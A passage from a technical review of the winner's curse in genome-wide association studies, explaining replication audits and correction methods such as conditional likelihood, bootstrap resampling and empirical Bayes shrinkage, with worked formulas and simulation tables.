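Filtering down to 39 papers left Palmer and Pe'er with fewer loci, and a smaller set is easier to fit. They checked for this by drawing random subsets with the same power, and the fit rarely improved as much. They also tested the role of sample size more directly by putting the maximum sample sizes back into the calculation for the 39 papers. The predictions became too high again, clearly so at the stricter standard.

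The audit covers only internal replication, where the team that made the discovery also runs the second study. Palmer and Pe'er warn that replication by independent teams could be much less successful. They also found signs of publication bias. Among the 100 papers, those in the most prestigious journals, particularly *Nature Genetics*, tended to replicate more loci than their power could explain. This excess suggests that editors or authors selected papers for successful replication, which would mean the second sample is also subject to selection.

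### When the second sample comes from another population

A real association can fail to replicate in a new population because the reported variant is often only a marker, correlated through linkage disequilibrium with the variant that affects the trait. If both variants are measured in standard deviations, the marker's effect equals the causal variant's effect multiplied by the correlation between the two. That correlation depends on the population's history. If it is 0.9 in the discovery population and 0.3 in the replication population, the marker's effect falls to a third, even though the causal variant has the same effect in both. An expected z-statistic of 6 becomes 2, and the power to replicate at the 5% level falls from almost 100% to about 52%.

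No correction for the winner's curse can predict this drop, because even a perfect estimate of the marker's effect in the discovery population can be wrong for the other population. A signal far above the threshold needs hardly any correction, so its predicted power stays close to 100% and any failure stands out. The audit fits this account. Across all 100 papers, the 10% of loci with the strongest signals replicated less often than predicted, and the shortfall disappeared in the 39 papers with matched ancestry and correct sample sizes.

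There is less evidence on ancestry than on sample size. Only four of the papers whose discovery and replication samples differed in continental ancestry also reported a sample size for each locus, too few for Palmer and Pe'er to separate the two problems. They acknowledge that either feature could be a proxy for some other difference between the papers.

Geneticists now use the same reasoning to judge individual scans. In *Genetic landscape of adult executive function reveals a cell-type-specific developmental origin*, Rahman, Frkatović-Hodžić and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly people complete a puzzle that alternates between numbers and letters. They found nine loci in 84,238 UK Biobank participants and tried to replicate them in 9,932 people from another British study. To calculate the expected replication rate, they shrank the discovery effects with an empirical Bayes correction,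 multiplied the standard errors by 2.9 to allow for the smaller sample, and worked out the p-value each locus should reach.

By this calculation, they expected all nine loci to replicate at the 5% level and none after adjusting for the number of loci. Four replicated at the 5% level, and two survived the adjustment. Rahman and colleagues call this better than expected, but that is true only at the stricter level. Their method is also too crude because it treats a locus as certain to replicate whenever its expected p-value is below 0.05, when a locus right at that cut-off has only a 50% chance. Adding up each locus's chance of replicating, as Palmer and Pe'er did, gives about five replications at the 5% level and two or three at the stricter one, even with the uncorrected effects. The correction lowers both figures, so the results were close to what one should have expected from the scan.

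The locus with the strongest evidence in UK Biobank was one of the five that failed to replicate. It lies in *APOE*, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and its estimated effect in the second sample was less than a quarter of the original. Both samples had European ancestry, but the average age was 62 in UK Biobank and 52 in the second sample. A gene that affects thinking mainly in old age would have a smaller effect in the younger group. Chance could also explain the difference between the two estimates, which was not significant (p = 0.07).

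## Correcting for the significance threshold with a conditional likelihood

Readers of a published scan often have no second sample, only a variant's estimated effect, its standard error and the threshold it had to pass. A conditional likelihood corrects the estimate using just these three numbers. For each possible true effect, it measures how likely the observed z-statistic is among results that pass the threshold.

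### The likelihood of a result that passed

For a variant with observed statistic z and threshold c, the conditional likelihood of a true effect μ, in standard errors, is

L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)]

The numerator is the ordinary likelihood, the height at z of a normal curve centred on μ. It is greatest at μ = z, which is the naive estimate. The denominator is the power, the sum of the probability of a z above c and the probability of a z below −c, since effects in either direction can be significant. Power is lower for small effects, so dividing by it raises their likelihood relative to that of large effects and moves the peak of the likelihood toward zero. Multiplying the corrected μ by the standard error converts it to an effect size.

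To find the peak, take the logarithm of L and set its derivative to zero:

z = μ + [φ(c − μ) − φ(c + μ)] / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)]

The right-hand side is the expected z of a variant that passed the significance threshold, so maximizing the likelihood means finding the μ for which this expected z equals the observed one. The expression is the truncated-normal formula from the first section with a second tail added, which matters only when μ is close to zero.

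### From QTL mapping to published odds ratios

Allison and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind for QTL effects in 2002. They used the method of moments, which chooses the parameter that makes a theoretical average equal to the observed one. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* (So, Yip and Sham, 2010) points out that matching the expected z in this way gives the same answer as maximizing the conditional likelihood.

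Zöllner and Pritchard introduced the conditional likelihood to case-control studies in 2007. They estimated each genotype's frequency in the population and the disease risk for people who carry it, conditioning on the scan having detected the variant. The method also requires the overall prevalence of the disease. According to Forde and colleagues, it removed much of the bias even when power was low, but left the corrected values slightly too small. Xiao and Boehnke later simplified the model to two quantities, the variant's frequency in controls and the difference in frequency between cases and controls. Their correction usually reduced the bias and MSE of the log odds ratio, except for large effects with high power.

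Zhong and Prentice (2008) studied two-stage designs, in which researchers test many variants in some participants and only the promising ones in the rest. One of their estimators chooses the μ for which the observed z is the median, instead of the mean, of the results that pass the threshold. Another takes a weighted average of this estimate and the naive one. The weighted version did best in their simulations and was nearly unbiased except at very low power, though it varied more than the naive estimate at low to moderate power. In *Correcting "winner's curse" in odds ratios from genomewide association findings* (2010), they applied their approach to published results for four cancers and type 1 and type 2 diabetes, and the adjusted odds ratios were broadly consistent with replication studies.

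The correction that Ghosh, Zou and Wright proposed in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* (2008) needs only the estimate and standard error that ordinary statistical software reports, so readers can often apply it to a published study without the original data. It works for quantitative traits as well as diseases. In their simulations, the corrected estimates had less bias and a lower mean squared error than the uncorrected ones, especially for modest effects.

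### Three ways to summarize the curve

Ghosh, Zou and Wright proposed three estimators based on the same likelihood. The first is its maximum, the μ at which L is greatest. The second is the mean of the curve after rescaling it to an area of one:

∫ μ L(μ) dμ / ∫ L(μ) dμ

So and colleagues note that this mean can be read as a Bayesian estimate with a flat prior, which treats every value of μ as equally plausible before seeing the data. The third estimator is the average of the first two.

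The table gives all three for the genome-wide threshold, c = 5.45.

| Observed z | Maximum | Mean | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 8.0 | 7.98 | 7.91 | 7.95 |

At z = 8, every version of the correction changes the estimate very little. At z = 5.6, the maximum removes more than 90% of the estimate, while the mean removes a little over half. Zhong and Prentice's median version also shrinks the estimate less than the maximum does, giving 1.1 at z = 5.6 and 5.1 at z = 6.0.

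Ghosh, Zou and Wright found that the maximum has a lower MSE than the mean when the true effect is close to zero, and a higher MSE when it is further away. Because the true effect is unknown, they suggested averaging the two as a compromise.

### Why estimates just above the threshold collapse

Lowering the observed z from 6.0 to 5.6 moves the maximum of the conditional likelihood from 4.6 to 0.5. The drop is this large because the expected z of a variant that passed the threshold hardly changes with μ at low power, as described in the first section. Even a variant with no effect has an expected z of 5.62 when it passes in the positive direction. An observed z of 5.6 is below the expected value for nearly any positive effect, so the best match is a μ close to zero.

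However, the data barely favour that match. At z = 5.6, the likelihood curve is so flat that its peak is only 1.6 times as high as its value at μ = 4. The mean is less extreme because it takes the whole curve into account.

Dividing by the power also discards the evidence that passing the threshold provides about μ. Under the ordinary likelihood, a z of 5.6 is about 120,000 times more probable if μ is 4 than if μ is 0.5. But a variant with μ = 4 is about 200,000 times more likely to pass the threshold, so after the division the likelihood is higher at μ = 0.5. Treating the two values as equally plausible among the variants that pass assumes that the scan contains about 200,000 variants with μ near 0.5 for every one with μ near 4. A scan of a million variants could then contain at most five with μ near 4.

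The maximum therefore overcorrects real effects that land near the threshold. A variant with μ = 5.45 passes half the time, and in about one in eight of those passing samples, its z is below 5.6 and the maximum is 0.5 or less. For a variant with μ = 4, the same is true of a quarter of passing samples. Averaged over all passing samples, the maximum is about one standard error too low for both variants, while for a variant with μ = 1 it is about half a standard error too high. Xu and colleagues describe the same pattern, with too much correction for large effects and too little for small ones.

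These errors add substantially to the MSE. The next table compares the MSE of the naive estimate, the maximum and the mean, in squared standard errors, again for c = 5.45.

| True μ | Power | Naive | Maximum | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0004% | 21.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7.8 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 7% | 3.7 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 5.45 | 50% | 1.0 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| 6.5 | 85% | 0.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
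| 8 | 99.5% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Both corrections greatly improve on the naive estimate at very low power, but both are worse than it at 50% power. The maximum is already worse at 7% power. Ghosh, Zou and Wright acknowledge that there is no particular reason to expect the maximum to be optimal here. The usual arguments for maximum likelihood assume a likelihood curve with a sharp, roughly symmetrical peak, but this curve is flat and lopsided near the threshold.

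The simulated scan from MRC IEU in the previous section, in which 33 variants passed the significance threshold, gives a similar result. The first column below shows the average error for the variants with positive estimates, and the second shows the root mean squared error for all 33.

| Estimate | Average error | Root mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 0.0127 | 0.0153 |
| Maximum | −0.0039 | 0.0166 |
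| Mean | −0.0008 | 0.0097 |
| Average of the two | −0.0024 | 0.0129 |

The maximum removed most of the bias, but its errors were larger than those of the naive estimate. The mean did better on both measures. These results come from a single simulated dataset, though Forde and colleagues also found that conditional likelihood methods tended to perform poorly in a wide range of simulations and in UK Biobank data.

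The errors matter less to someone who needs a total over many variants, because mistakes about individual loci can cancel out. This may have helped Zhong and Prentice's correction in Palmer and Pe'er's audit. So and colleagues also needed an overall figure, the number of variants underlying a disease, which they estimated by dividing the disease's heritability by the average share of variance that each variant explains. Inflated effects would raise that average and make the count too low, so they corrected for the winner's curse first. They concluded that hundreds to nearly a thousand variants underlie each of the traits they examined, which included blood lipids, type 2 diabetes and Crohn's disease.

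### Confidence intervals after selection

A corrected estimate also needs an interval that allows for selection, and Ghosh, Zou and Wright developed a method for constructing one. One way is to keep every μ for which the observed z lies in the middle 95% of the z values that would pass the threshold. At z = 8 the interval runs from 5.9 to 10.0, almost the same as the ordinary interval of 6.0 to 10.0.

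At z = 6.0, the ordinary interval runs from 4.0 to 8.0 and the conditional one from just above zero to 7.8. The conditional interval nearly reaches zero, even though the p-value is about 2 in a billion, because about 4% of variants that have no effect but pass the threshold have an absolute z above 6. Among results that pass, a z of 6.0 is therefore only modest evidence of an effect. The conditional interval has the correct coverage among these results, and it is wide because a z near the threshold gives little information about the size of the effect.

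### What the threshold leaves out

The conditional likelihood treats each variant as if it were the only one tested, so it does not correct ranking bias. In the first section's example of a million variants with no effect, the largest z was about 4.9. If the researchers report only results with a p-value below 1 in 100,000 (an absolute z above about 4.42), maximizing the conditional likelihood reduces the estimate from 4.9 only to 3.2, although the true effect is zero.

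Ranking can also matter for a variant far above the threshold. The top variant in the MRC IEU simulation had a z of 7.26. The maximum of the conditional likelihood lowers this to 7.17 and its mean lowers it to 6.97, but the variant's z in the replication sample was 5.45. Replication estimates also have errors, so one variant proves little. But a z of 7.26 is weaker evidence of a large effect when it is the largest of a million than when it comes from a single test, and the conditional likelihood gives the same correction in both cases.

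The corrected estimate also depends heavily on c. With z = 6.0, the conditional likelihood is highest at 4.6 if the variant had to pass the genome-wide threshold, but at 5.8 if the researchers would have reported any variant with a p-value below 1 in 100,000. Assuming the wrong threshold can therefore shift the estimate by more than a standard error.

When researchers choose the threshold themselves, they can redo the correction each time they change it. For example, researchers try a range of p-value thresholds for including variants in a polygenic risk score, which predicts a person's risk of a disease by adding up the estimated effects of many variants. *Winner's Curse Correction and Variable Thresholding Improve Performance of Polygenic Risk Modeling* estimates each effect by maximizing the conditional likelihood, and repeats this at every threshold to find the best score. The same variant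 can therefore have different corrected effects in two scores built from the same scan.

Sometimes there is no threshold to put into the formula. In the psoriasis scan described in the first section, researchers chose variants for follow-up by rank, without specifying a cut-off. Other studies have a clear threshold but may also report only the strongest of many correlated variants in a region, or only those that were significant again in a second sample. A likelihood could in principle condition on each of these steps, but the analyst would have to state them as a rule and calculate the probability of passing all of them for every possible μ.

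## Estimating the bias by resampling: the bootstrap

Geneticists often choose variants by a procedure that is easy to carry out but hard to describe in a formula. A bootstrap correction only requires them to repeat the procedure. They draw new samples at random from the people in the real study, repeat the whole selection in each sample, and measure how much the effects of the selected variants are overestimated. They then subtract the average overestimate from the real study's effect estimates.

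### Imitating a second sample

To make a resample, researchers draw n people with replacement from a study of n people, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The probability that a given person is left out is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% in a large study. The resample serves as the discovery sample, and the left-out people serve as the replication sample. Researchers find the top variant in the resample, estimate its effect in both groups, and record the difference between the two estimates.

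Unlike splitting the sample, the bootstrap does not reduce power, because researchers still search for variants in all the data and use the resamples only to estimate the bias.

*Reduction of selection bias in genomewide studies by resampling* (Sun and Bull, 2005) introduced the method for linkage scans, an older approach that looks for stretches of chromosome shared by relatives with the same trait. These studies were small, and the corrections could be drastic. *“Model” Selection Bias in Genome-Wide Genetic Mapping Studies* (Sun, 2008) gives an example from the Framingham Heart Study, with about 1,700 people in 330 families. Two loci appeared to explain 55% and 46% of the variation in blood pressure, more than 100% in total. The bootstrap reduced these figures to 13% and 11%.

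Sun and Bull proposed three estimators. Write N for the naive estimate, D for the average estimate in the resamples and E for the average estimate in the left-out people:

- shrinkage: N − (D − E)
- out-of-sample: E
- weighted: 0.368 × N + 0.632 × E

The weight of 0.632 is the share of people who appear in an average resample. Wu, Lee and colleagues compared the three in simulated families in *Resampling methods to reduce the selection bias in genetic effect estimation*. The table shows four of their results. The effect measures how much more DNA affected relatives share at the locus than chance would predict.

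| Locus | Power | True effect | Naive | Weighted | Out-of-sample | Shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chromosome 1 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Chromosome 9 | 52% | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Chromosome 3 | 22% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Chromosome 6 | false positive | −0.01 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The shrinkage estimator did best on the false positive but overcorrected the real loci. Wu and colleagues recommend it when power is below about 20%, and the weighted estimator otherwise. This advice is hard to follow because power depends on the true effect, which the researcher is trying to estimate.

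### The steps in a GWAS

Faye and colleagues extended the shrinkage estimator to GWAS in 2011, so that it could correct a whole list of variants instead of just the top one. Poirier, Faye and colleagues (2015), in *Resampling to Address the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Analysis*, set out the procedure:

1. Run the scan and rank the variants that pass. Code each variant so that its estimated effect is positive.
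2. Draw a resample and repeat the scan with the same threshold, ranking rule or both.
3. Take the variant at rank k in the resample, which may not be the one at rank k in the original scan. Estimate its effect in the resample and in the left-out people, and record the gap.
4. Repeat many times, and average the gap over the resamples in which at least k variants passed.
5. Subtract the average gap from the naive estimate at rank k. If the result would be negative, set it to zero.

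Two adjustments to the gap prevent overcorrection. The first accounts for allele frequency. If p is the frequency of the less common allele, the standard error is proportional to 1/√(2p(1 − p)), so rarer variants have noisier estimates and larger gaps. Suppose the variant at rank k has a frequency of 50%, but in one resample a variant with a frequency of 5% takes its place. Faye and colleagues multiply that resample's gap by √(0.05 × 0.95) / √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.44, before averaging.

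The second adjustment is needed because the resample and the left-out people come from the same fixed group. When people whose data support an association are over-represented in the resample, they are scarce among those left out. In a large study, the left-out estimate is on average as far below the full-sample estimate as the resample estimate is above it, so the raw gap between the two is about twice the excess in the resample. Faye and colleagues add the expected shortfall back to the left-out estimate before they calculate the gap. Sun and Bull's shrinkage estimator lacked this step, which helps explain why it overcorrected the real loci in the table.

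### Psoriasis and blood sugar

In 2011, Sun's group released BR-squared, a program that carries out the procedure, and tried it on two scans that each had a second sample for comparison. In one, the psoriasis scan from the first section, researchers had selected variants by rank alone, and the program did the same in each of 1,000 resamples. For eight of the ten variants that had replicated, it reduced the estimated effect by more than 60%, which brought the estimates much closer to the follow-up results. It hardly changed the estimate for a variant in the HLA region, which the scan had very high power to detect.

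Some corrected estimates were lower than the follow-up estimates. However, the original team counted a variant as replicated only if it was significant in the follow-up sample, so those follow-up estimates are probably a little too high themselves. The nine variants that failed to replicate have the opposite bias, which Sun's group call the "loser's curse". Their follow-up estimates tend to be too low because a variant was put in this group only if it missed significance in the follow-up sample.

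Reductions of this size greatly change the plan for a replication study. For an effect β and a sample of n people,

expected z ∝ β√n

If β is half as large, √n must double to keep the expected z the same, so n must quadruple. For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the expected z must be 2.49. Suppose the naive estimate implies that 1,000 people are enough. If the true effect is half the estimate, 1,000 people give an expected z of only 1.24 and 34% power, and reaching 80% power takes 4,000 people. If the true effect is 60% smaller than the estimate, it takes 6,250.

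One of the nine failed psoriasis variants had an odds ratio of 1.36 in the scan. If that estimate were accurate, 2,000 patients and 2,000 controls would be enough to replicate the association. The follow-up study had about 5,000 of each and did not find a significant effect, but this is weak evidence against the association. The follow-up odds ratio was 1.07, which is about 4.5 times smaller on the log scale, and detecting an effect that small would take about 41,000 patients and 41,000 controls.

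The second scan looked for variants that affect HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, in 667 people with type 1 diabetes who received conventional treatment in a clinical trial. Of 841,342 variants, one passed the genome-wide threshold. The trial's other treatment group, with 637 people, provided an independent estimate of that variant's effect from measurements taken before treatment began.

| Estimate | Effect on log HbA1c |
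| --- | --- |
| Naive | 0.045 |
| Bootstrap of this variant alone | 0.037 |
| Conditional likelihood | 0.032 |
| Bootstrap of the whole scan | 0.003 |
| Independent group | 0.005 |

The two corrections that account only for the threshold removed less than a third of the estimate. The bootstrap of the whole scan, which also accounts for this variant having the largest of 841,342 test statistics, removed over 90%. Its near-perfect match with the independent group's estimate is partly luck, since that estimate has a standard error of 0.0095. Even so, the independent estimate's 95% interval ends at about 0.024, below both threshold-only corrected estimates.

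The program took 45 minutes of computing time to correct the psoriasis estimates. Calculating confidence intervals took 22 days, because the program has to repeat the entire correction in each of 100 further resamples.

### How the correction varies with power

Poirier and colleagues adapted the method to studies of how long a disease takes to develop. They used genetic data from the same diabetes trial to simulate 5,000 studies of severe kidney disease, each with 5,444 people and 1,213 variants. The table gives the average error of each estimate among the studies in which the variant passed the threshold. Effects are log hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which people develop the disease.

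| Power | True effect | Naive | Conditional likelihood | Single-variant bootstrap | Whole-scan bootstrap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| 50% | 0.22 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| 9.3% | 0.21 | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| 0.7% | 0.12 | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.13 | +0.08 |

The whole-scan bootstrap was clearly the best at low power but overcorrected at high power. A strong variant usually keeps its rank in the resamples, with little overestimation. In some resamples, though, a weaker variant takes that rank by chance, and its much larger overestimation is included in the average that researchers subtract from the strong variant's estimated effect.

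Poirier and colleagues still recommend the whole-scan version to teams that want to replicate several variants and expect many false positives. An estimate that is too low leads to a larger study than necessary, which is expensive but makes the weaker variants more likely to replicate.

They also corrected the estimates for the top 15 variants in the real data and combined them into a risk score for each patient. With the naive estimates, the patient with the highest score seemed to develop kidney disease at 2,018 times the rate of the patient with the lowest. After correction, the ratio was 17.

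### A version for summary statistics

Faye and colleagues' method requires individual genetic data. Forde and colleagues developed a version that needs only the estimated effects and standard errors, and it was competitive with the best corrections in their simulations and in UK Biobank. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the z-statistic of every variant in the scan and sort them from highest to lowest.
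2. For each variant, draw one simulated z from a normal distribution centred on its observed z, with a standard deviation of 1.
3. Sort the simulated values. At each rank, subtract the observed z of the variant that now holds the rank from its simulated z. The difference is the excess at that rank.
4. Plot the excess at each rank against the original z at that rank, and fit a smooth curve called a cubic smoothing spline.
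5. Subtract the height of the curve from each original z, and multiply by the standard error to get the corrected effect.

One draw per variant is enough because the curve averages over neighbouring ranks. The method never changes an estimate's sign or increases its absolute value.

Here is an example with five variants. A straight line through zero replaces the spline, since five points are too few for a curve.

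| Rank | Original variant and z | Variant and z after the draw | Excess | Smoothed excess | Corrected z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, 2.8 | B, 3.1 | 3.1 − 1.5 = 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | B, 1.5 | A, 2.3 | 2.3 − 2.8 = −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | C, 0.2 | C, −0.1 | −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | D, −1.3 | D, −1.2 | −1.2 + 1.3 = 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 5 | E, −3.2 | E, −4.1 | −4.1 + 3.2 = −0.9 | −0.9 | −2.3 |

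B comes first in the simulated ranking because the draw added 1.6 to its z. Chance probably also helped A rank first in the original data, and B's excess is a rough estimate of how much it added to A's z. The excess at the bottom of the ranking is negative, so the correction moves E toward zero as well.

This procedure accounts for ranking because the top variant's excess depends on how many others are close enough to outrank it. If A's z had been 10 and the others below 3, A would have ranked first in every draw, and its average excess would have been zero. The procedure doesn't use a significance threshold. A variant that passes by luck has the same error in its z whether researchers select it by threshold or by rank, and the correction is the same for both.

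### Why some bias remains

In a real study, chance moves each estimate away from the true effect. A bootstrap can only imitate this by moving resampled values away from the estimates, and the winners' estimates are already too large.

Suppose a variant with μ = 4 reached z = 6.0, passing the genome-wide threshold of 5.45. A bootstrap of this variant alone draws values around 6.0. About 71% of them pass, and those average about 0.5 above 6.0, whereas the actual bias at μ = 4 is 1.9. Comparing against the people left out of each bootstrap sample doesn't solve the problem, because they come from the same study. Poirier and colleagues point out that if the study overestimated the effect, the estimate in the left-out people tends to be too high as well, so the gap between it and the bootstrap sample's estimate is too small.

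Sun found a similar result in simulations of a single locus with a threshold of one in a million. At 10% power, the naive estimate was 49% too large on average and the bootstrap estimate 20% too large. The maximum of the conditional likelihood was 26% too small, and its root mean squared error was more than twice that of the bootstrap. At 50% power, the bootstrap was almost unbiased but no more accurate than the naive estimate.

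Ranking all the variants together removes more of the bias, but not all of it. In the earlier example of a million variants with no effect, the largest z averages 4.86. Each simulated z in Forde and colleagues' method is the sum of two independent errors, one from the study and one from the draw, so its standard deviation is √2 and the largest simulated z averages 4.86 × √2 = 6.87. On average, half of this comes from the draw, so the estimated bias is 3.44. Subtracting that from 4.86 leaves an estimate of 1.42, although the true value is zero.

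With no real effects, the method therefore removes about 71% of the bias, however many variants there are. If the true values of μ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the same reasoning gives

share of bias removed = √[(1 + τ²) / (2 + τ²)]

This is 82% when τ² is 1 and 96% when it is 10. (Another approach, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, uses resamples smaller than the original study.)

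Even an unbiased correction can be too imprecise for planning a replication study. For one of the type 1 diabetes variants in the British scan, Sun reports a corrected 95% interval for the odds ratio of 1.08 to 1.42. A replication study would need 6,000 people at the lower end of that interval and 350 at the upper end.

### Rare variants tested as a group

Some variants are so rare that a study has almost no power to detect them individually. Geneticists instead test all the rare variants in a gene together and, if the result is significant, estimate their average effect. Soave, Hayalioglu and Sun (2025), in *Winner’s curse in rare variant analysis*, studied the bias in these estimates. They took the real genotypes of 321 people for 11 rare variants in one gene, let four affect a simulated trait, and generated 2,000 datasets. In a second set of simulations, they reversed the direction of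 one of the four effects.

The table shows the average effect for the gene in datasets where the group test was significant at the 5% level.

| Direction of the four effects | Power | True average | Naive | Bootstrap | Conditional likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | 26% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| One reversed | 13% | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The conditional likelihood did slightly better here than the bootstrap. This is consistent with the earlier results, because Soave and colleagues tested only one gene and so had no ranking bias to correct, unlike a scan of thousands of genes. When they made two of the effects much larger and gave them opposite signs, the bootstrap did better. The true average was 0.13, and the bootstrap estimate was 0.20, compared with 0.27 for the conditional likelihood.

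When variants are tested as a group, selection can also make an individual variant's effect look too small. Most group tests are either linear or quadratic. A linear test adds up the signed evidence from each variant, so opposite effects cancel. A quadratic test squares the evidence before adding it, so effects in both directions count toward significance.

In the simulations with one reversed effect, the three variants with positive effects were overestimated by 38% to 75% when a linear test was significant. The reversed variant had a true effect of −0.93 but an average estimate of −0.51. Its effect offsets those of the other three, so the test is more likely to be significant in samples where chance makes the reversed effect look weak. With a quadratic test, a large estimate in either direction makes a significant result more likely, and Soave and colleagues found that all four effects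 were overestimated in size.

A bootstrap correction for each rare variant would be impractical because seven of the 11 variants had only one carrier each among the 321 people. That person is either in the resample or among those left out, so the variant's effect cannot be estimated in both groups.

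## Using all the variants at once: empirical Bayes shrinkage

Empirical Bayes methods start from the distribution of true effects, whereas a bootstrap correction starts from the observed estimates. Researchers estimate this distribution using every variant in the scan, significant or not. They then replace each variant's estimate with the average true effect of variants with similar estimates.

### A normal prior

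Suppose the true effects β in a scan follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². This distribution is the prior, which describes what to expect of a variant before looking at its own data. The variant's estimate b equals β plus a normal error with standard deviation se. By Bayes' rule, the density of β given b, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

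exp(−β² / 2τ²) × exp(−(b − β)² / 2se²)

The exponent is quadratic in β, so the posterior is also a normal curve and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives β/τ² = (b − β)/se², and therefore

posterior mean = b × τ² / (τ² + se²)

The estimate shrinks by half when its standard error equals τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. If all the standard errors are equal, the variance of the estimates across the scan is τ² + se², so subtracting se² gives an estimate of τ². The method is called "empirical" because it estimates the prior from the data.

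*Analysis of independent cohorts of outbred CFW mice reveals novel loci* uses a normal prior to predict how associations found in one group of mice will fare in another. If the discovery sample has N₁ animals and a z-statistic of x, and the replication sample has N₂ animals, then

expected replication z = x × √(N₁N₂) σ² / (N₁σ² + 1)

where σ² is the variance of the true effects, in units where a sample of N animals gives an expected z of √N times the effect. With equal samples and N₁σ² = 3, a discovery z of 6 predicts a replication z of 4.5. A second version of the model adds effects specific to each study, such as differences between laboratories. If these have a third of the variance of the shared effects, the prediction drops to 3.6.

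A single normal curve describes most scans poorly, because most variants have little or no effect and a few have a large one. Suppose only 1,000 of the million independent variants in a scan affect the trait, and the μ of those 1,000 follow a normal distribution with variance 9. The variance of μ across all million variants is then 0.009. A normal prior with that variance shrinks a z of 8 to 0.07, although almost any variant with a z of 8 in this scan has a real and large effect.

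### A mixture of null and real effects

The usual remedy is a prior with two parts. A share π of the variants has no effect, and the effects of the rest follow a normal distribution with variance τ². The posterior mean is then

(1 − γ) × b × τ² / (τ² + se²)

where γ is the probability that the variant has no effect, given its estimate. Bayes' rule gives γ by comparing how well the two parts of the prior account for b:

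γ = π N(b; 0, se²) / [π N(b; 0, se²) + (1 − π) N(b; 0, se² + τ²)]

Here N(b; 0, v) is the height at b of a normal curve with mean zero and variance v.

In *Large-scale machine learning-based phenotyping significantly improves genomic discovery*, Alipanahi, Hormozdiari and colleagues (2020) fitted this model to a genome-wide association study of the vertical cup-to-disc ratio, a measurement of the optic nerve that doctors use to diagnose glaucoma. A machine learning model had measured the ratio from eye photographs of 65,680 people in UK Biobank. The best fit had π = 0.958 and τ² = 0.000427, so about 4% of variants had an effect or were correlated with one that did.

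The table shows what this fit implies for variants with frequencies of 50% and 5%. It assumes a trait with a variance of 1, for which the standard errors are about 0.0055 and 0.013, respectively.

| Observed z | Corrected z, frequency 50% | Corrected z, frequency 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 5.45 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 5.8 |

At a z of 3, the common variant still probably has no effect, which accounts for most of the shrinkage. At the genome-wide threshold, the chance of no effect is negligible, and the estimate shrinks by only 7%. The rarer variant's estimate shrinks more at the same z because its standard error is larger relative to the typical effect.

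Alipanahi and colleagues checked the correction against an earlier study of 23,899 people. For the 214 of their 299 significant variants that appeared in its results, they regressed the earlier study's estimates on their own corrected ones. The slope was 0.983 with a standard error of 0.041, close to the value of 1 that accurate estimates would give. The test was fairly easy to pass, though. If the correction had shrunk every estimate by 7%, the uncorrected estimates would have given a slope of about 0.92, only two standard errors below 1.

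Corrections matter more when a trait depends on many tiny effects. Kweon, Burik and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between common genetic variants and income*, combined data from 32 cohorts, for an effective sample size of 668,288, and found 207 lead variants. After they adjusted for the winner's curse, one extra copy of the median lead variant was associated with a 0.30% higher income, or about $169 a year for a typical full-time worker in the United States. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these effects were 0.18% and 0.60%, and no variant explained more than 0.011% of the variance.

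In a sample of that size, the standard error is about 0.06% of income even for the most common variants, so an estimate had to reach about 0.33% to pass the genome-wide threshold. At least half of the corrected effects are therefore smaller than any estimate that could have been significant.

### Tweedie's formula

The mixture model can still have the wrong shape, since real effects need not follow a normal curve. Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean for any prior at all, without estimating the prior. Let p(z) be the density of the observed z-statistics across the whole scan. Then

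E(μ | z) = z + d/dz log p(z)

To derive it, write p(z) as the average of φ(z − μ) over the prior g(μ):

p(z) = ∫ φ(z − μ) g(μ) dμ

The derivative of φ(z − μ) with respect to z is (μ − z)φ(z − μ), so

p′(z) = ∫ (μ − z) φ(z − μ) g(μ) dμ = p(z) × [E(μ | z) − z]

Dividing by p(z) and rearranging gives the formula. The prior drops out, leaving only the density of the observed z-statistics, of which a scan provides up to millions.

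The correction is the slope of the log density, which measures how quickly variants become scarcer as z increases. Suppose a scan has half as many variants near z = 5.5 as near z = 4.5. The log density falls by 0.69 over that unit, so a z of 5 is corrected to about 4.3. The correction is downward because variants with smaller true effects are more numerous, so more variants reach 5 through upward error than through downward error.

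If no variant has any effect, p(z) is the standard normal density and its log has a slope of −z, so Tweedie's formula estimates every effect as zero. This removes all of the bias, while the bootstrap for summary statistics leaves some of it. With a normal prior, Tweedie's formula reduces to the shrinkage formula above.

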